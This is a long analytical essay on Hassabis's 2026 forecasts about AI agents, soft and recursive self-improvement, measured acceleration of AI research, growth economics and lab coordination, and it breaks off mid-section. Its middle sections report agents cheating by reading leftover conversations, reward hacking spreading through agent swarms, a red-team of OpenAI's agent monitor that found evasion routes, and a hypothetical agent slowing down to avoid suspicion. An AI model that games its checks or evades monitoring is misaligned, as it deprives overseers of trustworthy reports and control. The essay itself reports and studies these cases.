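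The harness gave each agent one of seven roles. One took the user's request and supervised the project, another divided the work into milestones, and others planned, wrote code, reviewed it or tried to break it. An auditor looked for cheating. After starting a set number of subagents, the agent managing the milestones saved its notes to files and handed over to a fresh copy of itself, because its context window was filling up. A timer restarted agents that got stuck. Much of this setup compensates for the weaknesses in memory and long-range planning that Hassabis says AI still has.

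Google acknowledged that the system lacked, among other things, support for decimal arithmetic and the barriers that keep one program from interfering with another. It also acknowledged that undergraduates often build simple operating systems, so Gemini had probably seen many examples in training. As a harder test, the team asked the agents to reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game system. The agents followed a published method and built a small version that taught itself to play on a 9×9 board.

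In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called the claim that this took "a single prompt" misleading, because Google mentions further down that its prompts ran to many thousands of lines. Those lines probably include the standing instructions for the seven roles. If so, the user may have typed only one request, but the agents were also following a lot of other text that people had written. Google did not say how many attempts it made or check whether the agents had copied existing code. It also kept the code, the full prompt and the logs private, so nobody else could check.

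Rabanser and colleagues still thought the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which is a generous reading given how little Google published.

Later results were easier to check. Google (2026) reported on 31 August that the same kind of agent team, now using Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a conjecture about cycles named after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and Lean confirmed the proof. The agents also sped up parts of Eigen, a widely used open-source mathematics library, which now includes their changes. Compared with a private operating system that can play Doom, these results are much better evidence for Hassabis's view that agents were becoming useful.

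### Mythos as a warning shot

Hassabis cited Mythos Preview as an example of society being unprepared. Anthropic restricted the model in April because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Hassabis told Axios that Mythos "was probably a good warning shot across the bow", and Axios described businesses and governments as caught unawares.

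In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

The episode was only a warning because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. Another developer might have released a similar model immediately. Organizations outside Project Glasswing had only about two months to act on the warning before 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

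### What has the practice shown?

One lesson is that agents behave differently in groups. During Google's demonstration, the agents finished their first complete operating system suspiciously fast, and the team discovered that the agents had been reading undeleted conversations from earlier runs. Google added anti-cheating measures and started again.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests that such cheating can spread. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

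A company could test one of these agents alone, reasonably conclude that it was honest, and then find that a team of them was not. It is much better to discover this with agents that write software than with systems that run a power grid.

The practice run also worked for monitoring, because outsiders found a weakness and OpenAI changed its methods. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

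But some of what people learn from current agents may not apply to better ones. The agents in Google's demonstration cheated clumsily, and their speed exposed them. An agent that understood how its supervisors worked might slow down to avoid suspicion, so a monitoring system that catches today's agents may not catch stronger ones. A system that misses today's agents will probably miss stronger ones too, which makes failures during the practice run more informative than successes.

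### Soft and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement goes further than the soft kind because AI improves AI, and each improved system speeds up the next improvement. Hassabis told Axios that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused on that", and he expected it to bring faster research and new risks. Axios itself added that systems were not yet improving on their own.

There is no sharp boundary between the two. A coding agent that helps engineers build a better coding agent is already part of a loop. The loop counts as soft because people still choose what to try, judge the results and decide what to train next. It could speed up enough to produce the intelligence explosion that Good described only if AI took over most of those decisions.

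Definitions of recursive self-improvement also differ. Axios describes it as systems "materially accelerating their own development", which a very good coding tool might already do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet".

In the same keynote as Hassabis, Pichai (2026, *I/O 2026*) said that Google's internal coding tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. He said this had created "a powerful feedback loop" that helped to improve Gemini 3.5. The sixfold rise in about two months shows that Google's engineers were using the tools much more, but it doesn't measure how much faster they were working, because agents also use tokens on failed attempts.

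### In which fields could the loop close?

Hassabis gave his fullest answer in January, in the Davos debate with Dario Amodei that Gee transcribed. He left open whether the loop could fully close, but said he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics. He was less sure about natural science and robotics, where experiments and hardware slow progress. He also raised the more theoretical question of how much of natural science AI could solve with engineering and mathematics alone.

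The AI entrepreneur Richard Socher, who was starting a company to build self-improving models, was bolder. He argued that "AI is code, and AI can code", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He thought that having AI improve its own code could automate the scientific method.

The slogan leaves out a lot of AI research. A computer can check whether a training program runs, but researchers may need weeks of computing to learn whether a new method produces a better model, and the benchmark they use may measure the wrong thing. AI research is therefore somewhere between Hassabis's easy and difficult cases. Amodei also said in the debate that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, giving chip manufacturing and model training time as examples. He still thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work.

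### Why faster coding isn't enough

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 55, with 50 days for the other work and five for the coding, so research as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if coding takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

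1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 50 days, so it could be finished at most twice as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI has to speed up the rest of the work too.

| Coding | Everything else | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No faster | 1.8 times faster |
| Instant | No faster | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.3 times faster |
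| 10 times faster | 5 times faster | 6.7 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |

Once coding is ten times faster, doubling the speed of everything else would speed up research far more than making coding instant. The rest of the work includes choosing which ideas to test, designing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. For research to become five or ten times faster, AI would have to do much of this or make it unnecessary. Choosing ideas is an obvious difficulty, because frontier models did badly at judging research proposals in the TASTE experiments.

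The calculation also explains why companies' figures for code output can be misleading. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit how much code a team could produce, however fast the coding became. If that other work took half the team's time, code output could at most double.

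Anthropic's engineers are well past that, so they must be doing the other work faster too, or writing more code for each useful result, and probably both. When code takes little effort to write, engineers write programs they would once have considered a waste of time, such as a tool for a single experiment. These programs are useful, but less so than the ones they would have written anyway. So eight times as much code doesn't mean that research is going eight times as fast.

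### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how much research has sped up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

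The main public measurement combines many benchmarks into one index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends heavily on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But when METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than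 its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 percent of a doubling, its help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The example above, where AI speeds up only the coding, gives the same figure. Its numbers are made up, so the match proves nothing, but the example shows that progress can nearly double while people still do all the other work.

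METR's description of Anthropic is consistent with that. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could come soon.

How soon AI can improve itself depends on the remaining bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that matters most for predicting what happens next.

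The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Is it AI, or more computers?

An argument about METR's 80 percent soon followed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computers to test their ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but Tadepalli was interested in the computing power used for experiments. The argument uses a simple model:

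software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 1.8 times as productive but their computing power stays the same. Progress becomes only 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast, because the researchers have more ideas to test on the same machines. If the company also provides 1.8 times as much computing power, which it would have good reason to do, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. After accounting for the extra computers, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

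This is partly an argument about how to count AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still indirectly responsible for what the computers added. But the distinction matters for recursive self-improvement. Although a program can copy itself in seconds, a company needs time to buy chips, build somewhere to put them and find the electricity. If each advance requires more of all three, progress can still speed up, but no faster than the company can supply them. This supports the doubts that Hassabis and Amodei expressed at Davos about how far hardware would limit the loop.

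### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for its threshold of dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

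In May, such a threshold had still looked some way off. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that month that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought Anthropic had given inadequate evidence for this and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Hassabis was describing this kind of partial automation when he spoke of soft self-improvement.

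By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might well be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

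At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

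That doesn't contradict METR's finding, though it sounds evasive next to it. METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold covers capabilities overall, including work that is much harder to score. The announcement is therefore mostly a forecast by people with access to unreleased models, not evidence that AI had started improving itself.

### Automated researchers

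Some experiments have tested whether AI can do the research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

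This goes further than Hassabis describes, because the agents came up with ideas as well as writing code. But people had already chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them. An agent that can score each attempt may try hundreds of methods and keep the best, even if it can't tell in advance which will work. That would explain how AI can beat experienced researchers here while doing no better than chance at choosing between research proposals. The lack of taste may not matter much to someone with a good measurement and plenty of computing power, but it matters more when each attempt means training a frontier model.

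Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same strength. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said the system had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, cutting total training time by 1 percent.

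In a narrow sense this is AI improving AI, and it happened a year before Hassabis said that systems weren't yet getting better on their own. But the saving was so small that Google would need about 69 of them in a row to halve the training time (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). People also chose which calculation to improve and wrote the test. AlphaEvolve is therefore a good example of the kind of loop Hassabis thought possible when he spoke at Davos, one that works where a computer can check the answer.

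### Does his May description still hold?

Hassabis was right that people were still in charge. In December, no laboratory was known to have a model that could train a better successor without people, and METR had looked for signs of such a model with unusually good access. Chen and colleagues' agents were the clearest exception to his picture of AI as a tool for engineers, but people had set the problems the agents worked on.

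"Soft" understated the effect, however, which may have nearly doubled the pace of progress at one of Google's main rivals. The acceleration that METR measured began in late 2025, so some of it was under way when Hassabis spoke. Experts outside the laboratories had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

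Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. These projections assume that the acceleration will keep building on itself. The table above gives a reason to doubt that. If AI mostly speeds up the parts of research it is already good at, the gains will shrink as those parts take up less of the total time, unless AI also gets better at the rest.

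His own October forecast implies something in between. In May he expected AGI around the middle of 2030, roughly four years away. If he had assumed the old pace of progress, a doubling of speed in everything would have moved the date to the middle of 2028, but he moved it only to about April 2029. He hasn't explained the change in these terms, but it would fit a belief that AI is speeding up AI research without yet helping as much with continual learning and original judgment.

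## How large a change does he expect, and do economists agree?

Hassabis expects AGI to change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years. Economists surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the US economy to grow only slightly faster than usual. The disagreement is mainly about bottlenecks. Faster coding speeds up AI research only until the rest of the work holds it back, and many economists expect similar bottlenecks to limit growth in the whole economy.

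### Ten times the size, ten times the speed

In McDowell's transcript of the Stanford talk, Hassabis puts the effect of AI at "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", meaning over a decade instead of a century. He multiplies the two tens to get a hundredfold effect, which he says is probably an underestimate. He repeated the claim in his July essay but qualified it with "perhaps".

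He didn't say what he was measuring. Economists would probably choose income per person, so suppose that it grows by 1.5 percent a year for a century. (This is a round number for illustration, not an estimate for any country.) Income then multiplies by 1.015^100, or about 4.4. The formula could mean at least three things:

| Reading | Income after ten years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
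| A century's growth in a decade | 4.4 times as high | 16 percent |
| Ten times the century's gain, in a decade | 35 times as high | 43 percent |
| Ten times the century's growth in logarithmic terms, in a decade | 2.9 million times as high | 343 percent |

In the second row, income rises from 1 to 4.4, a gain of 3.4, and ten times that gain takes income to about 35. The third row counts doublings. Income doubles a little over twice in the century, so ten times as much growth means about 21 doublings, which requires income to multiply by 4.4 every year. Someone who earned $50,000 at the start would earn about $146 billion a year at the end.

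We can rule out the third reading, since no economy could physically produce that much. The first reading fits his remark about a decade instead of a century and matches how The Paper quoted him in October, but it uses only one of his two factors of ten. The second uses both and also gives his hundredfold figure, because the average yearly gain in income would be 100 times as large as during the original century. So if he meant anything exact about income, he meant growth of about 43 percent a year.

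He probably didn't mean the formula that exactly. The essay compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire, and he includes cures for diseases, which GDP measures badly. The formula is clear enough as a figure of speech, but he also wants economists to start planning for the change, and a finance ministry would need very different plans for 16 percent growth than for 43 percent. Even 16 percent is about eight times the normal US growth rate.

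### Would scarcity end?

Hassabis told the Stanford students that if the technology goes right, people will live in a "post-scarcity world". He said it would be a "non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence" and would need a new economic system, because the existing ones were all designed for scarcity. He wanted economists of John Maynard Keynes's stature to work on this. *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hassabis called the same idea "radical abundance" in February.

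This conflates a zero-sum world with scarcity. In a zero-sum world, one person can gain only if another loses, and economic growth ended that long ago. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, to roughly 20 times its starting level, and most of the increase did not come from making anyone else poorer. But growth has not ended scarcity, because people still can't have everything they want and have to choose.

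Keynes is an awkward example for Hassabis. In the Depression-era essay that Levin mentioned on stage, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people might then work only 15 hours a week. He was about right on income, since 2 percent annual growth from 1930 to now would multiply it almost sevenfold. But people came to want more, and most still work full time. The first reading of Hassabis's formula, a 4.4-fold increase, is within the range that Keynes wrongly expected to solve the economic problem.

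A better argument for a new economic system is that most people live on wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI can do all essential thinking. Growth probably accelerates, physical capital such as machines and buildings becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income paid for human work falls towards zero. Most of the gains would then go to whoever owned the capital, unless governments redistributed them. Hassabis is worried about this too, and said that the benefits must not go to just a few people, companies or nations. But the problem arises in the model because capital is still scarce, so he can make this argument without predicting an end to scarcity.

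### The case for slow growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists at the business school that hosted Hassabis's talk, have made the most detailed case that AI's effects will be slow. Jones starts from the history of growth in the United States, which stayed near 2 percent through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but Jones writes that "you and I are not 100 million times more productive."

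His explanation is "weak links". Production takes many tasks, and doing more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. A builder who gets unlimited free architectural drawings still needs land, bricks and bricklayers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that AI performs some tasks in unlimited quantities, and that these tasks currently account for a share *s* of GDP. If nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

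(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Tasks that AI performs without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | GDP up 0.9 percent | Up 2 percent | Up 6 percent |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Up 19 percent | Up 50 percent | Up 238 percent |

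Even unlimited free thinking would make the economy only 19 percent larger on their preferred assumption. The table also shows how much the gain depends on *σ*. The gain grows without limit as *σ* approaches 1. "If nothing else changes" is a large condition, because the formula leaves out the effect of faster research and any useful work that people might do after AI took over their old jobs.

Jones and Tonetti include research in a second model, which they simulate over the coming decades. If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential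 tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti don't mean the infinite income literally, but it is a singularity in the strict sense that Chalmers described. Even in this extreme case, growth in 2040 is well below the 16 percent that the mildest reading of Hassabis's formula requires.

The exact dates deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti mark the March draft as preliminary, and Princeton's (2026) summary of a February talk gave the delay before explosive growth as 75 years. They also used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement". In the main version, machines have improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

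Growth also has physical limits. AI can't create more land or natural resources, and power stations and factories take years to build. People also have to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies this as the ultimate weak link, because even if AI did 99 percent of the work and people only had to check it, the checking would still limit growth.

### What happens when the last weak link goes?

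Other economists think growth could explode because machines may eventually replace all the weak links. In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy with AGI, for example, machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth.

Their argument starts with ideas, the source of long-run growth in most of these models. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so an economy needs more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. The number of human researchers can't increase very fast. But if AI could do research, a richer economy could build more computers to run it, and the extra research would make the economy richer still.

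In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth either explodes or eventually slows, depending on whether machines can do the last few essential tasks. Every time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The doubling also makes machines about 17 times as productive (2^4.13) at tasks they already do. If machines do everything, output and the research budget both rise at least 17 times, which is more than the eight times needed, so growth keeps speeding up. But the doubling makes people only about 1.4 times as productive (2^0.5). If some essential tasks always need people, those tasks eventually limit output, the research budget falls behind, and growth slows down.

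Anton Korinek, one of the best-known economists on this side, describes three loops that reinforce each other. According to a Chinese-language summary from ShanghaiTech, AI designs better chips, writes better AI software and speeds up technology in general, and each of these makes AI more capable. Korinek thinks that automating a moderate share of research with AI could be enough to start explosive growth. However, the conditions may be hard to meet. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) uses the word "demanding" for the conditions in a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson on the automation of AI research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

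*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, calls much of a talk by Jones sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. That growth would fall between the first two readings of Hassabis's formula, but it would come several years after the start of the decade he has in mind.

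By Hassabis's definition, AGI would remove the weak links that depend on human thought, but not necessarily those that depend on manual work. He said in January that robots were still far behind athletes, and even very good robots would need factories to build them and electricity to run them. His formula requires both AGI and a very large number of capable robots, so he could be right about AGI in 2029 or 2030 and still be wrong about the ten years that follow.

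### Are economists ignoring AI?

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "a little bit astounded" by how sceptical economists were. They ask him, "Where's it coming in the GDP?" He told Axios the same week that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough".

Economists have been paying more attention than this suggests. The summer issue of the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives* had a symposium on AI (Conversable Economist, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, 2026). In that issue, Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. In the month of Hassabis's talk, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quoted an article saying that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but were starting to take seriously the possibility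 that it soon could.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, is the best evidence of what economists think. It covered 69 leading economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories and does coding tasks that take a person five days. Yet the median economist expected economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year.

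The economists gave several reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Energy, chips and data centres are in short supply. The population is ageing, and wars or trade disputes may cancel out some of the gains.

The median growth forecast was 2.5 percent in all five groups surveyed, including economists and employees of AI companies, according to the abstract of the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Governments and private forecasters usually predict 1.7 percent over the long run, so all five groups expected AI or something else to raise growth. Hassabis disagrees with most people who have forecast growth, including some in his own industry.

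But his complaint looks fairer when applied to the survey's rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14 percent chance. In that scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots can do almost any job in a home or factory faster than people. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050 in that scenario. It is hard to see which weak links would keep growth that low for 20 years once robots can build more robots. Jones and Tonetti, whose model emphasizes bottlenecks, get growth of almost 10 percent by 2040 if the economy automates as fast as the computer industry. The economists were unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, but even 7 percent is less than half of what the mildest reading of Hassabis's formula requires.

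AI already adds to GDP, though mostly through spending. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimated in February that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026. This doesn't show that AI has made workers more productive, because a new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it.

Measured productivity may take longer to rise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the usual pattern a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganizing and training, much of which the statistics miss, and the gains appear later. The internet boom of the late 1990s eventually raised growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Estimates of AI's effect over the coming decade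 range from less than 0.1 points a year (Daron Acemoglu) to 0.7 (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel). Both date from 2024, before AI agents worked well, so they are probably too low. But even a boost several times the higher estimate would fall far short of a century's growth in a decade.

"Where's it coming in the GDP?" is therefore a poor objection to a forecast about AGI, which doesn't exist yet, though it is a good question about today's AI. Hassabis replied at Stanford by repeating that AGI would be ten times the Industrial Revolution. An economist would want to know which weak links he expects to disappear, and when.

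### How fast can people and organizations change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of Hassabis's premises than most sceptics do. They call advanced AI transformative and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously, but they expect slow change in people and organizations to hold back its effects. They criticize AI company heads who predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years, a prediction very close to Hassabis's own.

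They give medicine as an example. AI may well find new drugs much faster, but those drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Two of the three had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI decades after its invention.

Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, asking, for example, whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Hassabis would probably agree, since he too says the outcome depends on what people do in the next few years. But they disagree about how long the changes will take. Hassabis's formula allows ten years for changes to hospitals, courts, schools and power grids that took several generations after the Industrial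 Revolution.

The strongest reply on his behalf is that old organizations don't all have to change, because new companies can build everything around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. That could happen quickly in software or design, but it is harder where the law decides who may practise, as in medicine, or where a new company depends on existing infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. Voters can also slow the change. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, writes that the US elections in November showed voters' anger about data centres.

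Slow adoption would not necessarily give people more time to prepare for the dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward. Raising output takes improvements to almost every link in the chain, while someone who wants to do damage has to break only one.

### Would visible benefits win people over?

Hassabis thinks the industry should answer the public's doubts with results, which is why he asked for "20 AlphaFolds". Levin agreed that a real advance in health might change people's minds, but neither offered evidence that it would.

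AlphaFold itself is weak support. Hassabis told the students that three million researchers in 190 countries use it "pretty much every day". (Lichtenberg says only that more than three million use it, which is easier to believe.) He said it had helped scientists work on neglected diseases, because they could start designing drugs without first spending years finding the shapes of the proteins involved. He said it had also helped with crops that can resist climate change, since few people had studied plant proteins. This record is impressive and goes back several years, but American opinion of AI is still very negative. Twenty more tools like it could do little to change that, because most people never use AlphaFold, and a patient who takes a drug it helped create may never hear of it.

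Hassabis's other example concerns opportunity rather than cures. He said that AI is hugely popular with young people in India because it gives them the same tools as people in Silicon Valley. This suggests that people judge AI by what it does for their own prospects.

A successful drug from Isomorphic Labs would be easier to notice. Hassabis told Lichtenberg that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient". He hopes to cut the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, so that the company can use profits from rich countries to find cures for poor ones without needing a return on them. In October he said people might soon start to feel AI's benefits directly, and that he saw difficulties but no insurmountable obstacles.

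In February, Isomorphic hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of 2026, but by 17 November it had not announced any. That day Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis said the money would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) noted that the company hadn't published the data, named the first drug it would test or said when the first person would receive it. The company still had about six weeks to meet its target.

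Isomorphic's drug design system is clearly better than AlphaFold 3, but knowing where a molecule attaches to a protein doesn't show that the molecule is safe or cures anything. The first trials will mostly measure how the drugs behave in the body and what dose patients can tolerate. If later trials take as long as usual, Hassabis's October forecast puts the arrival of AGI before most patients can get a drug that Isomorphic designed.

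Even a cure might not settle the argument, because many people's objections have little to do with medicine. Someone who fears losing a job or doesn't want a data centre nearby could be grateful for a new cancer drug and still vote against the data centre.

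## What did he ask governments and laboratories to do, and what followed?

Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a body that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. He hoped it would be running by the end of 2026. By early December the leading laboratories were planning their own version without government oversight, but it does not appear to have opened.

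### The prisoners' dilemma

Levin pointed out at Stanford that Hassabis had long wanted the leading laboratories to regulate themselves, for instance by not releasing dangerous technology, and asked whether he still thought this could work. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis replied that the laboratories were "in a prisoners' dilemma". Making a model safer takes time, so a company that skips the work gains an advantage over one that does it.

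In the prisoners' dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two sides acting sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had cooperated. As an illustration, laboratories A and B could each take their time over safety or rush, with the results scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and A's score listed first. Hassabis himself gave no numbers.

| | B takes its time | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes its time | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
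| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A scores 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A scores 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and so does B in the same position. Both therefore rush and score 2, although they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful. This can happen even if everyone involved is worried about safety, as Hassabis said the heads of the laboratories were.

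An outside rule can change the result by penalizing a laboratory that rushes. In this example, any penalty of more than one point would make being careful the better choice, whatever the other laboratory did.

The real race differs from the table in ways that could make cooperation easier. Laboratories release models repeatedly, so one might be careful now in the hope that its rivals will be careful next time. A company has less reason to do this if it thinks the next model could decide the race, and Hassabis called the competition "pretty life or death" for the companies. A catastrophe would also hurt the laboratory that caused it. If A thought rushing was dangerous enough, its score for rushing alone might fall from 4 to below 3, and A would then prefer to be careful as long as B was too. Laboratories in that position would need a reliable way to check on each other more than they would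 need penalties.

A second race, between the United States and China, could continue even if a US rule bound every American laboratory.

### The project he would have preferred

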